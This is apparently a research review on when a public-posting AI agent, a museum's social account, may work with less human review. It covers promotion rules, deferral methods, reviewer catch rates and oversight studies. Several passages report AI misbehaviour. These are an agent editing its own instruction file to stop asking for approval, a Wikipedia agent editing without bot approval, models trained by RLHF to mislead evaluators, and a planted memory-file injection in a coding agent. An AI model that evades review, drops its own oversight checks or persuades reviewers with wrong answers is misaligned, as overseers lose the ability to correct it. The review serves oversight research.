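An agent that never needs correction can't qualify for promotion, because the rule requires its correction rate to be lower than it was three windows earlier, and a rate of 0% can't fall. A worse agent that improves from 12% to 4% does qualify. The owner could fix this by requiring improvement only from an agent that started above the threshold.

Chance also affects the comparison. If an agent's true correction rate stays at 4%, its latest window of 100 answers will look better than the earlier one about 43% of the time, and the rule would then reward an improvement that didn't happen. Larger windows make the threshold test less subject to chance, but an agent that isn't changing will still seem to improve nearly half the time.

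Falling corrections can also come from a tired reviewer. The figures in the museum example fit two very different histories:

| Window of 100 answers | Corrections | History A: the agent improves | History B: the officer's attention falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 12 errors, all caught | 12 errors, 12 caught |
| 2 | 9 | 9 errors, all caught | 12 errors, 9 caught |
| 3 | 6 | 6 errors, all caught | 12 errors, 6 caught |
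| 4 | 4 | 4 errors, all caught | 12 errors, 4 caught |

In both histories the agent qualifies for promotion. Weber and Taneja acknowledge this danger and link it to automation complacency, the decline in a reviewer's attention when a system is usually right. They recommend monitoring the reviewer's engagement and periodically planting known errors to see whether she catches them. The promotion formula doesn't include the results of those checks, so an owner should add a minimum catch rate as another condition.

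The rule also counts a moved comma and a false accusation equally, as one correction each. A 4% correction rate could be harmless if the corrections are small changes to tone. But if they are fixes to wrong prices, an agent that posts 20 answers a day will publish about four wrong prices every five days once nobody corrects its answers. The museum should count serious errors separately and apply the rule of three to those.

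Automatic demotion also depends on somebody checking the agent's answers after it starts working alone. If nobody does, the correction rate falls to zero and can't trigger a demotion. When the officer audits two of each day's 20 answers, she needs 50 days to fill a window of 100 audited answers, and the agent publishes 1,000 answers in that time. A serious error should therefore trigger demotion immediately.

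Weber and Taneja's pilot doesn't show whether the rule works in practice. They tested their system's answers on professional-advice material, using 40 to 60 prompts in each part of the experiment. One AI model wrote the answers and another scored them from 0 to 1 for qualities such as grounding in the source material and appropriate caution. The average score was 0.717 when the system simply retrieved documents, and rose to 0.957 after it had organised the professional's methods and style into guidance.

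The scores are reported without confidence intervals or significance tests, and they were given before any human reviewed the answers. The results suggest that better guidance can improve a model's answers, at least as judged by another model. But no agent was promoted or demoted in the experiment, so the results provide no evidence about how safely an agent works after promotion.

### Average success and consistency

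Even a correct average doesn't show whether an agent fails on the same questions every time or unpredictably, and that difference matters to an owner. Two agents might each answer 80% of visitors' questions correctly. Agent A always gets the same eight of ten common questions right and the other two wrong, while Agent B gets each of the ten right four times out of five, with no pattern to its failures. The officer can promote A for the eight questions it handles well and answer the other two herself. She can't do that with B, because any of its answers might be wrong.

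*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) measures this difference by running each task several times. If an agent succeeds on a share *s* of its attempts at a task, its consistency on that task is (2*s* − 1)². The score is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. Agent A scores 1 on every question, while B scores (2 × 0.8 − 1)² = 0.36. If five visitors ask the same question, B has a 33% chance of answering all of them correctly.

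The researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, with five runs per task. One set of tasks required web browsing and work with files. The other simulated an airline's customer service, where the agent talked to customers and changed bookings. Consistency was low across the models, including some that succeeded often. Over two years of new models, overall reliability improved moderately on the customer-service tasks and hardly at all on the more open-ended ones. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because a larger model can find more ways to attempt the same task.

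Customer service is fairly close to the museum's work, but this part of the study used only 26 simulated tasks, and none of the agents posted in public. Different software around the same models might also have produced different results. Still, the study gives an owner a reason to repeat questions before promoting an agent. The officer could take 20 real questions from visitors, run each five times without publishing the answers, and read the 100 drafts. If the agent gives two different closing times for the same day, she has found a problem that her record of single answers could easily have missed.

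Rabanser and colleagues suggest that organisations set minimum levels of consistency and safety before moving an agent from a trial to real use. They would require more from an agent that acts alone than from one whose work a person reviews. An agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant, but they think it could be unacceptable without supervision. They also keep safety out of their overall reliability score, so that good average behaviour can't hide a rare but severe failure. The museum should likewise record the agent's serious errors separately from any overall score.

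### When a good record no longer applies

A record covers a particular agent doing a particular kind of work, so it can be a poor guide when either changes. The simplest such change is a new topic. When Weber and Taneja gave their system requests on an unfamiliar topic, its average score fell only from 0.957 to 0.930, but it scored 0.770 for giving a clear and realistic next step and 0.870 for staying within appropriate limits. Switching to another way of generating answers restored the average, as scored by the same model judge. The pilot was small, but it shows that a respectable average can hide a weakness in one part of the work. If the museum's agent has only answered questions about tickets, its record provides little evidence of how it would respond to a question about returning looted objects.

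A clean record is also weak evidence that an agent can resist hostile readers if few of them have attacked it. Suppose only three of the 300 comments in the museum's trial contained an attack. At the 11.2% success rate that Anthropic measured for attacks on its browser agent in 2025, the museum's agent would get through all three unharmed about 70% of the time. Attackers may also wait until an account has more readers or fewer checks. Microsoft's chatbot Tay had no time to build a record. Microsoft shut it down 16 hours after its launch on Twitter in March 2016 because it was posting offensive tweets, which the company blamed on trolls. Rabanser and colleagues deliberately leave attacks out of their reliability tests, so a good score doesn't show that an agent can resist them. An owner needs to test the agent against attacks separately, without publishing the results.

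Changing an agent's model or prompt more directly undermines its earlier work as evidence of how it will perform. Rabanser and colleagues had another model reword each task without changing its meaning, for example from "cancel my subscription" to "end my plan". Many agents did noticeably worse on the reworded tasks, even though most coped well with simulated technical faults. The researchers didn't change the agents' standing instructions, but a small edit to those could plausibly have a similar effect.

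The museum can keep its old questions and run them again whenever it changes the model or the instructions. If the officer finds no serious error in 300 new drafts, she has an upper bound of about 1% on the new version's rate of serious errors for those questions, without waiting 15 days for visitors to ask them. But if someone adjusted the new version until it answered those same questions well, the test would underestimate its error rate on other questions, so some of the test questions should be new.

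Removing the reviewer is the hardest change to test. An agent that has worked only under approval has no record of what it does alone. It might behave well because it has read in its prompt that a person will check the result. Rabanser and colleagues warn that an agent can be consistent and robust while pursuing goals its user didn't intend, though they don't test whether agents behave differently when someone is watching.

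Supervision can also improve a record in a more ordinary way. If the officer corrects a jolly reply on Monday and the agent reads the corrected version before writing Tuesday's replies, her edit helps keep the tone steady. Without her, the agent can copy the tone of one strange reply into the next. The museum could handle approval in the surrounding software and leave it out of the model's prompt, so that the agent receives the same instructions with or without a reviewer. It could also first release a small share of answers without approval and audit every one of those the same day, which would give the officer some evidence about unsupervised work before she relied on it.

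### How Wikipedia approves bots

Long before AI agents, Wikipedia had to decide when bots could work with less supervision. Volunteers run these programs to make repetitive edits, such as removing deleted categories from articles. As of May 2024, the English-language Wikipedia's bot policy required approval for each task before a bot began regular work. The operator, who corresponds to an agent's owner, had to describe exactly what the bot would do and show that the community wanted it done.

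A group of experienced volunteers, the Bot Approvals Group, then usually authorises a short trial. The operator reviews the bot's edits and repairs its mistakes, and other editors can comment. If problems appear, the group can extend the trial until the community is confident that the bot works. The group then approves or rejects the task. Simple, uncontroversial tasks can skip the trial, especially if the operator has a trusted record.

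Approval covers only the task in the request. The operator can fix small faults without asking again, but a completely new task usually requires a separate request. Editors can ask for a review of an existing approval, which may lead to new conditions or withdrawal. Administrators can block a bot that goes outside its approved task. Operators of bots with administrators' powers must also watch them closely after any code update. The same precaution is sensible for an AI agent with a new model.

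The policy doesn't specify how many clean edits a bot needs for approval. It relies on people who understand the task to decide how large the trial should be, and on thousands of other editors to notice errors afterward. It also restricts what a bot can do alone. For example, a bot generally can't correct spelling without supervision, because an apparent mistake might be correct in a quotation or a name. The community can make exceptions for tasks where it accepts a certain error rate, such as reverting vandalism.

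This standard is much stricter than the one proposed for the museum's agent. Nearly every reply to a visitor depends on context, even when the facts come from an approved page. Wikipedia can also undo a bad edit more easily than the museum can undo a bad reply. The museum can adopt the separate approvals and the monitored trial, but it has far fewer people to catch errors that the trial didn't reveal.

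Editors applied these rules to an AI agent in March 2026. The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist* describes an account that wrote articles and edited others without bot approval. After volunteers recognised the writing as AI-generated, the account disclosed that it was an agent, and an editor blocked it. According to Gizmodo, the agent wrote in a blog post that the block was fair, but complained that it had been making accurate, cited edits for weeks. Even if that claim were true, the record could not replace approval, because nobody had agreed to the task or monitored a trial. The case also showed that an operator who never requests approval can avoid the trial until somebody becomes suspicious. Editors associate bots with speed and volume, but this agent worked at a human pace.

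Wikipedia's editors have since tightened the limits on what language models may do. Reporters' Lab's *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content* describes a guideline under which editors may use a model to suggest refinements to their own writing. They must review the suggestions, and the model must not add content of its own. A long record of accurate articles would not exempt an agent from that rule.

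### What Truth Terminal's record can show

Truth Terminal, an X account that began posting in June 2024, is a famous example of an apparently autonomous agent. Its creator, Andy Ayrey, built it on a version of Meta's Llama model. In October 2024 the account promoted GOAT, a cryptocurrency that other people had based on one of its recurring jokes. GOAT's market value passed $150 million within days, and the account's holdings were soon worth more than $1 million.

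The public evidence shows considerably more supervision than the account's reputation suggests. In mid-July 2024, Ayrey wrote that he was filtering the output and that "there's no unsupervised posting yet", according to Know Your Meme's *Truth Terminal* (2024). The introduction to the Collective Intelligence Project's interview *Andy Ayrey on Truth Terminal, Agentic AI, and Data Commons* describes "limited autonomy" to post. In the interview, Ayrey explains that he chooses among branches (alternative continuations of the text) and develops the ones he finds interesting. A Community Note from 20 October 2024, preserved by Birdwatch Archive (2024), also said that he curated and published the posts, but its author is anonymous and it cites news articles rather than direct knowledge.

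Ayrey's statements are good evidence that he reviewed posts in July and had a role in selecting their text. They don't establish whether he approved every later post, including the one that promoted GOAT on 10 October. He denied creating the coin and wrote that someone had told the account about it. His statements also omit how many drafts he rejected, why he rejected them, and what standard he would have used to allow unsupervised posting.

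When a reviewer selects which drafts to publish, the published posts alone can't show how the model would behave unsupervised. Suppose a reviewer chooses one draft in ten and publishes 300 good posts. The rule of three would put the error rate of the model and reviewer together at no more than 1%, but the reviewer also discarded 2,700 drafts, and hundreds of them might have been unacceptable. An owner who wants to use the account's history to justify less supervision has to keep the discarded drafts, record why each was rejected and count the serious errors among them.

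## How can an agent learn when to ask?

The drafts a reviewer rejects can also be used to train the agent. If the museum's agent could learn from them which replies the officer would change, it could send her only the doubtful ones and publish the rest. Handing a decision to a person or another system is called deferral. Nearly all the evidence that agents can learn to defer comes from simulations, robots and sets of test questions, not from accounts that post publicly.

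### Three things that people call learning

An agent can change through stored notes, further training or a new rule for asking. These differ in how quickly they take effect and how easily the owner can reverse them.

Suppose the officer changes "Hey folks!" to "Good morning" in a draft. The software can save both versions and add them to the prompt when a similar message arrives, without changing the model. Weber and Taneja start with this method in their Digital Apprentice. They expect corrections to affect the output within hours, and the owner can reverse the effect by deleting the corrections.

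Further training changes the model's weights, the numbers inside it that determine its output. Weber and Taneja would train the model only once enough corrections had accumulated, but they leave defining "enough" to future work. An owner who dislikes the result can return to a saved copy of the earlier model, but she can't read the weights to find out what the new one learned. In *Layered Mutability*, a framework for agents that modify themselves, Tallam (2026) treats weights as much harder to inspect and restore than stored text.

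The rule for asking can be a single number, such as "ask whenever the chance of an error is above 1%".

| What changes | When it takes effect | How the owner reverses it |
|---|---|---|
| Stored notes and corrections | Within hours, when the agent next reads them | Deletes or restores the notes |
| The model's weights | After enough corrections and a training run | Returns to a saved copy of the model |
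| The rule for asking | From the next message | Sets the old number again |

If the agent asks for help less often in June than in May, the officer needs to know whether its notes or its limit changed. Better notes may have made its replies more accurate. But if somebody raised the limit from 1% to 2%, the agent is as error-prone as before and publishes more of its doubtful replies.

### Asking as a decision about cost

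DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, weigh the cost of asking against the expected cost of an error, much as the officer did when she decided which actions needed approval. The difference is that the agent makes a new estimate for each reply instead of relying on one average error rate. It should ask when:

chance of error > cost of asking ÷ cost of an error

If a review costs the museum $0.50 and a bad reply costs $500, the limit on the agent's chance of error is 0.1% when the officer catches every error, as DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju assume. If she catches 80% of errors, the limit is 0.125%, the 1 in 800 given earlier. The agent can also use different limits for different mistakes. If the worst likely outcome is a clumsy sentence that costs $5, and the officer still catches 80% of errors, the agent can publish without review when its chance of error is below 12.5%.

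The helper's reliability matters too. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) derives a rule for a junior AI model that can pass its task to a senior one. At the last step, the junior should pass the task on if its chance of being right is lower than the senior's chance minus the ratio of the penalty for asking to the penalty for an error. If the officer answers questions about medieval weaving correctly 95% of the time, an agent that is truly 97% likely to be right should answer without her.

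Current models don't follow such a rule by default. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested eight of them on records of human decisions, including which comments on Wikipedia's discussion pages people had labelled toxic. Each model read a case and a statistic on how accurately a simple method predicted such cases. It made a prediction, then chose whether to act on it or pass the case to a person. GPT-5-mini passed half its cases to a person when the stated accuracy was about 53%, while the smaller GPT-5-nano did so at 91%. Larger models did not consistently pass on more or fewer cases. Switching models can therefore change how often an agent asks, even if its instructions stay the same.

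Telling models how much worse an error was than asking helped them decide when to ask, though mainly when they also reasoned at length. The researchers told the models that an error was four times as bad as asking, which meant the models should have asked whenever accuracy was below 75%. Qwen3.5-9B, a small model from Alibaba, made the right choice 62% of the time without this information, 64% with it, and 79% with both the information and extended reasoning. GPT-5-mini went from 65% to 87% with both.

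Further training worked best. After training on examples with the cost calculation written out, the Qwen model made almost no mistakes, even on a type of decision absent from its training. But the prompt still supplied the accuracy figure. When the researchers removed it, the model made one up and chose correctly only about 84% of the time. The training had taught it the arithmetic, but an agent answering the public also has to estimate its own chance of error, which is harder.

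### How an agent estimates its chance of error

The easiest estimate to get is the model's own confidence. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju inferred this from how often each model chose not to decide a case itself when it had no accuracy figure, and found overconfidence in 66% of 304 combinations of model and type of case. An owner who checks only a model's average confidence can miss large errors. GPT-5-mini's estimate of its accuracy averaged 80%, close to the true 78%, but it underestimated its accuracy by as much as 38 percentage points on some loan decisions and overestimated it by as much as 27 on some Wikipedia comments.

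Software can instead generate several answers to the same question and measure how many agree. This catches unstable answers, but a model can also give the same wrong answer repeatedly. Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, had two small Qwen models answer each question 20 times. When all 20 answers agreed on a question from MedMCQA, a set of medical exam questions, the larger model was right only 79% of the time and the smaller one 68%. Agreement was a much better sign of accuracy on school mathematics problems. If the museum's page of facts gives last year's closing date, 20 drafts based on it will probably all repeat that date.

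A third option is to train a separate predictor on cases where people already know whether the model was right. *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026) does this for content moderation. A small program estimates how likely the moderating model's decision is to be correct, and a person reviews the decision if the estimate falls below a limit. The paper sets that limit using cases kept out of training, and calculates the cost of a review from reviewers' time and hourly pay. Such a predictor can recognize only the kinds of mistake in its training data so, like a good record, it is a poor guide to new topics.

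None of these methods comes close to distinguishing a 0.1% chance of error from a 1% chance, which the museum would need for its $500 mistakes, so they are more useful for its $5 mistakes.

### A threshold with a guaranteed error rate

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that turns unreliable confidence scores into a threshold with a known error rate. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) applies it to robots that plan with language models. In the paper's example, a person tells a robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave when a metal bowl and a plastic one are on the counter. The model lists possible next steps and scores each. Steps that score above the threshold go on a shortlist. If the shortlist contains exactly one step, the robot carries it out, and otherwise it asks.

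The museum could set the threshold with nine old messages. The agent scores several possible replies to each message, and the officer marks the correct one. In this example, the correct replies score 0.95, 0.92, 0.90, 0.85, 0.80, 0.72, 0.60, 0.40 and 0.15. The officer wants the correct reply on the shortlist at least 80% of the time. The method adds one to the number of examples and multiplies by 80%, which gives (9 + 1) × 0.8 = 8. The eighth-highest score, 0.40, becomes the threshold.

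A visitor then asks whether the museum is open next Monday, a public holiday. The agent gives 0.52 to "closed, as on every Monday" and 0.44 to "open for the holiday". Both are above 0.40, so it asks the officer. When another visitor asks about wheelchair access, one reply scores 0.93 and the others score close to zero, so the agent sends that reply.

The guarantee comes from an argument about ranks. If the new message is of the same kind as the nine old ones, the score of its correct reply is equally likely to take any of the ten places in the combined ranking. The score therefore has at least an 80% chance of being in the top eight, which puts the reply on the shortlist. This holds even if the model's scores are poor, because poor scores lead to longer shortlists and more questions. When Ren and colleagues tried GPT-3.5, which was biased towards some answer letters, the robot's plans still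 met the 85% target, but the robot needed help in 86% of cases, compared with 67% for a better model.

In a test with a real robot arm that sorted toy food, the target success rate was 75%. The robot completed 74% of its tasks and asked for help at 58% of steps. A simpler threshold method planned equally well but asked at 72% of steps. Without help, the robot completed only 38% of its tasks. Across the simulated and physical experiments, the method reduced requests for help by 10–24%. The arm still needed help at least once in 92% of trials, and an agent that asked this often would frequently interrupt a single publicity officer.

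A strict target also requires many examples. Ren and colleagues used 400, which took between an hour and a half and four hours to label. For an error rate of 1 in 800, the museum would need at least 799 examples. With fewer, the formula puts every reply on every shortlist, so the agent always asks. The guarantee is an average over all messages, so all the errors could be in replies to complaints.

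The method's main weakness for a posting agent is that it assumes new messages resemble the old ones. On a social platform, messages can change within an hour if a post goes viral, the museum appears in the news, or people discover that a certain phrase makes the agent say something silly. The agent's own replies can also cause the change, since one witty answer may attract people who want to provoke another. Ren and colleagues deal with a narrower version of this problem, in which each of a robot's moves affects what it faces next. They calibrate on whole tasks instead of single steps. The museum could similarly calibrate on whole conversations, but that wouldn't help if next month's visitors ask about different things. The guarantee also assumes that the person gives the right answer when asked.

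In *Strategic Decision Support for AI Agents*, Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues (2026) propose a threshold that doesn't require messages to stay the same over time. The agent should ask when help is likely to improve its output, and it adjusts the threshold as it learns whether help was useful. Because it learns nothing from cases it handles alone, it also asks about a small random share of them. Suppose the museum's agent is confident about 1,000 replies and sends a random 50 to the officer anyway. If she improves two of them, about 40 of the 1,000 probably needed her help.

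In tests on medical diagnosis, household planning, mathematics and database questions, this method asked for help far less often than a model that decided for itself, with a similar or lower rate of missed cases. The tests used benchmark tasks rather than conversations with the public. After a sudden change, the threshold moves only once the agent has seen some of the new cases, so the first visitors to write could still get bad answers.

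### Learning from a person who takes over

Imitation learning trains a system on examples of a person doing the task. *RLIF* (2023) explains that the system never copies the person perfectly, so it ends up in situations the examples don't cover. The museum's old messages might include hundreds of good answers but none in which the officer had to recover from a joke about a visitor's late husband.

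Interactive imitation learning fills these gaps. The agent works until it gets into difficulty, then a person takes over, and the person's actions become new training examples. If the officer steps in after the bad joke and apologises, the agent gains an example of what to do in a situation it created. It then asks for help less often, even if the limit for asking stays the same, because fewer situations are unfamiliar.

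Robotics researchers have measured this decline. In *Robot Learning on the Job* (2022), the share of time under human control fell with each round of training, and by the third round the robot worked alone most of the time. *I3L* (2026) had three people supervise a robot arm that hung up mugs, with 25 attempts per person in each of three rounds. The cumulative share of human control fell from 16.1% to 11.8% for the first person, from 34.6% to 19.9% for the second, and from 16.4% to 14.7% for the third. The second supervisor took over about twice as much as the others in the first round, so the share partly depends on each supervisor's habits.

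In those experiments, someone watched the robot and chose when to step in, which isn't possible for an account that answers people overnight. *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (2025) has the robot request help itself, but then the robot must again estimate when it needs help. Mistakes are also harder to see in a reply than in the robot's task, because a supervisor can see a mug fall but may miss a wrong date. Fewer takeovers are therefore weaker evidence that a posting agent has improved, and a falling correction rate could mislead the promotion rule for the same reason.

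### Deferring to a larger model

An agent can defer to a larger model instead of a person. In *ReDAct*, Piatrashyn, Kotelevskii and colleagues (2026) built an agent from a small, cheap model and a large, expensive one. The small model proposes each action, and the software calculates that model's uncertainty from the probabilities it gave to the words it produced. If the uncertainty is above a threshold, the large model reasons about the step from scratch and chooses the action.

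The researchers set the threshold on 100 practice runs so that the agent would call the large model about five times per run. This limits how often the agent asks but, unlike conformal prediction, does not guarantee anything about the error rate. They then tested the agent on 400 household tasks in ALFWorld, a text simulation where an agent might have to find an apple, heat it and put it on a table.

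| Agent in ALFWorld | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Small model alone (Qwen3-80B) | 68.3% |
| Small model, deferring at random to GPT-5.2 | 77.0% |
| Small model, deferring to GPT-5.2 when uncertain | 80.8% |
| GPT-5.2 alone | 78.3% |

The deferring agent matched the large model while using it for only about 15% of steps, at a total cost of roughly $16 instead of $45. Deferring at random produced most of the improvement, and the uncertainty score added less than four percentage points, not much more than the statistical error. On MiniGrid, a simulated maze, the deferring agent fell short of the large model, reaching 95% while GPT-5.2 alone reached 99%.

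The timing of the requests is a greater concern for posting. In ALFWorld, the agent deferred mostly towards the end of a run, after the small model had gone wrong and become more uncertain. Some recovery is possible in a simulated kitchen, but a posting agent that first asks for help at the sixth message of an argument has already published five.

ReDAct shows that uncertainty can help decide when to use a better model, but not that an agent can recognise a post its owner would reject. A larger model may have no more information than the small one about the museum's promises to a donor, and both would read the same malicious comment.

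### When the expert is busy

A larger model is always available, but the museum's officer may have 30 messages waiting. Saketos and colleagues (October 2026) account for this queue when deciding whether the agent should defer. They weigh the benefit of asking against the expert's time on the current question and the extra delay for later ones. With the settings in their main experiments, the agent should not defer if its chance of being right is above about 69%, and that limit falls as the queue grows.

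Their agent also has to learn how reliable its confidence scores are, and its only evidence comes from the questions it defers. An agent that is lucky early on can therefore stay overconfident. Suppose it is right 79% of the time when its 20 answers agree, and the officer checks five such cases. There is a 31% chance that all five are correct. The agent could then conclude that it is always right when its answers agree, stop asking about those cases and never see the evidence that it is sometimes wrong.

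To avoid the trap, Saketos and colleagues have the agent act on a cautious estimate, the lowest accuracy reasonably consistent with the answers checked so far. This estimate is low when few answers have been checked, so the agent asks often at first, and it rises as evidence accumulates. On the medical questions, where agreement was a poor guide, a method that took the agreement score at face value had 20 to 65 times as much avoidable loss as the best version of the cautious method. On the mathematics questions, where agreement was a better guide, the simple method was competitive over the period tested.

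The experiments used existing test questions and simulated experts who were never wrong. The simulated agent also has to give its own answer when the queue is full, so its riskiest answers go out on the busiest days. The museum's agent could instead tell the visitor that a colleague will reply tomorrow. It should do that for anything that names a person or makes a promise, rather than lower its standard because the officer is busy.

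### Learning what the reviewer lets through

All of these methods need someone to mark which answers were right, and in practice an answer usually counts as right if a reviewer approved it. If the officer always checks prices but never checks the dates of historical events, a reply with a false date counts as correct. A predictor trained on her decisions will estimate the chance that she approves a reply, which can be very different from the chance that the reply is true. The agent will then ask about prices but publish false dates without asking.

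Training can make this worse by rewarding the model for exploiting the reviewer's weaknesses. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) studied models that learned from an imperfect stand-in for correctness on reading questions and programming problems. The models became better at persuading evaluators, even when their answers were wrong. When training rewarded actual correctness instead, the rate at which evaluators approved wrong answers rose much less. On the reading questions, the models rewarded for correctness often gave unconvincing explanations, and evaluators chose "unsure" more often. An agent that needs to know when to ask should give an honest answer, even an unconvincing one, rather than a persuasive wrong one.

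Community Notes on X offers some evidence from live posting. *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025) proposed that AI models write notes, only people rate them, and the ratings help train the models. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026) describes a version in which people can also suggest changes, and the system may then revise the note. Many raters together are less likely than one officer to have a blind spot, and notes score well when people with different views find them helpful.

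*AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026) found that 13% of one AI writer's notes earned a "helpful" status and 1.1% were rated unhelpful, compared with 18% and 4.1% of human notes. The AI notes arrived later and so collected fewer ratings, which makes the comparison uncertain. A helpful rating also doesn't prove that a note is accurate. Because every note goes to the raters, the results don't show whether the AI could have chosen which ones needed checking.

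The museum can reduce the problem by recording approval and correctness separately. Each week the officer could check every claim in 20 approved replies against the original documents, and use only those results to set the threshold for asking.

### Instructions that an agent rewrites itself

Some agents keep their standing instructions in a file that they can edit, often called SOUL.md, which describes their character, values and limits. The software adds this file to the prompt, so an edit affects the agent's next action. On Monday the museum's agent might notice that a cheerful reply got many likes and change "be polite" to "be polite and playful". On Thursday it adds "answer critics with humour". A week later it decides that asking about tone wastes the officer's time and removes the instruction to do so. Each edit follows plausibly from the one before, but together they could produce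 an agent that mocks critics without asking, which nobody approved.

Tallam calls this compositional drift, and argues that restoring the old file may not fix it because the agent has also saved memories under the new instructions. In a small experiment, GPT-4.1-mini began with a careful self-description. Tallam replaced it with a decisive one, let the agent accumulate memories, and then restored the original. Another model scored how strongly the agent's answers to five workplace problems showed the decisive style. The score rose from 2.0 to 7.0 and fell only to 5.4 after the restoration, so 68% of the change remained.

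A larger pilot with two model families also found that answers stayed different after the restoration. But the memories it used were general technical questions unrelated to the change in style, and Tallam concedes that any extra text in the prompt might have had a similar effect. Neither experiment involved public posting. In both, the researcher rewrote the self-description, so they tested how well a change can be reversed rather than how often agents drift on their own.

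Outsiders can exploit the same files. *Tracking the Behavioral Trajectories of Adapting Agents* (2026) describes a demonstration in which Cisco researchers inserted malicious instructions into Claude Code's memory file. The coding agent treated these instructions as authoritative in later sessions and on other projects. A posting agent that saves notes about its conversations could store a hostile comment in the same way.

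The officer should let the agent propose changes to its instructions but store them where the agent can't edit them, and the surrounding software should enforce the rule for when it must ask. She should also save dated copies of the instructions and memories together. If the agent starts to behave strangely, she can restore both to the same date and rerun her old test questions before it publishes anything on its own.

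## How well do human reviewers catch mistakes, and what can replace them?

Approval, promotion and training all depend on a reviewer who notices when something is wrong. The museum assumed in its calculations that its publicity officer catches 80% of errors. In tests, people who review AI agents have usually caught a smaller share, and in one test they caught 14%. Most of this evidence comes from coding agents and simulated assistants, not from accounts that post in public.

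### What experienced users do

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines how people supervise agents in ordinary use. Anthropic sampled 998,481 individual actions by agents that other companies built on its models, but it couldn't see how they fitted together. It also had whole sessions from its own coding agent, Claude Code, and could compare new users with experienced ones. An AI model labelled the records because privacy rules prevented staff from reading them.

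New Claude Code users, those with fewer than 50 sessions, let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By about 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Interruptions also rose, from roughly 5% to 9% of turns, where a turn is everything the agent does between starting work and stopping. Anthropic interprets the two trends as a shift from approving actions to monitoring the agent.

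Fatigue could also explain the rise in automatic approval. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents damaging files. Automatic approval played a part in 80 of them, and some users had turned it on to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. Another 31 involved prompts that showed a command without making its effect clear.

Fatigue doesn't explain the interruptions as well, since a tired user would presumably interrupt less. But an interruption doesn't always mean the user caught a mistake. In Anthropic's sample, users supplied missing technical context or a correction in 32% of interruptions, and 17% came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* also points out that experienced users still let more than 90% of turns pass without intervening.

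Differences in users and tasks could explain both trends. The comparison covered people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published it the following February, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions had averaged at least about five a day. People who used the agent that often may have trusted it from the start. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more human input, and that the product started new users on manual approval.

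The work was also changing. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) found that the share of sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19% between October 2025 and April 2026. Each prompt from someone who knew the subject well led to about 12 actions, compared with five for a novice, so experts had more actions to interrupt. Neither study counted the mistakes that users missed, so the data can't show whether experienced users supervise better.

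Even if Anthropic is right about programmers, its conclusion doesn't apply well to posting. A public post is visible before anyone can stop it, so an officer who watches the museum's account can only prevent later posts.

### How many mistakes people catch

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of Claude Code's approval prompts. A later Anthropic post, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, puts the figure at 97%. These rates don't prove that users are careless, because if 1% of the museum's replies contain an error, a perfect reviewer would approve 99% of them. To measure how many errors people catch, a researcher has to know which requests were bad.

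In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without professional software backgrounds supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and shopping. Seven of the assistant's 18 attempted actions went beyond what the user had asked for. One group had to approve or deny every action. Its members spent about eight seconds on each action and approved 40% of the unrequested ones. In that group, 7 of the 34 people approved a public post announcing that the user was travelling.

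Long-term fatigue can't be the reason, because the session took about 11 minutes. The participants may have judged whether an action looked helpful instead of whether anyone had requested it. For example, 30 of the 34 approved an unrequested call to the airport to confirm the flight, while only 12 let the assistant read private messages. Some may have wanted the extra help, and their choices had no real consequences. But the museum's officer could make the same mistake by approving a friendly reply that offers a school a free tour.

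People who wrote their own rules in advance did worse. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, but approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions the software asked them about. They approved the public post in 15 of 31 cases. Yan did not assign everyone in this group at random, and the comparison of approvals was exploratory, so the cause is unclear. Still, writing an "ask" rule does not guarantee that it will protect the owner.

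The lowest catch rate comes from Anthropic's test of Claude Code. Hyrax's *Claude Code Goes Auto-Default Aug 14* (2026), a software vendor's blog post, reports that 1,053 paid testers caught only 13.6% of the dangerous commands that researchers had planted. At that rate, the museum's approval of a reply would save 68 cents instead of $4, barely more than the 50 cents it costs. The commands were technical, and the officer would probably find a rude reply easier to recognise. A wrong closing date is harder to spot because it looks like any other date.

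### Why attention fades

Human-factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, have described automation complacency for decades, and even conscientious reviewers can suffer from it. If one reply in 800 contained an error, the museum's officer would see an error only about every 40 days. In between, she would find nothing wrong, and each clean reply would give her a little more reason to skim the next one.

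*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) applies this research to AI agents. People handle routine decisions with quick mental shortcuts and don't easily switch to slow analysis when an unusual case appears. They may accept a system's suggestion even when it's wrong, and are more likely to agree with an answer if they read it before forming their own.

Reviewers can lose skill as well as attention. Lisanne Bainbridge described this in 1983 as an irony of automation. The more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets, so she is least prepared when it fails and she has to intervene. If the officer stops answering visitors herself, she may not learn that the side entrance has closed, and she could then approve a reply that sends a wheelchair user there.

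Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi conclude that overseeing agents weakens the abilities that oversight requires. They also describe a possible feedback loop. If a developer treats quick approvals as a sign of success and trains the agent on them, the agent may learn to write confident summaries that are easy to skim. Reviewers would then read less, and their approvals would become even less informative.

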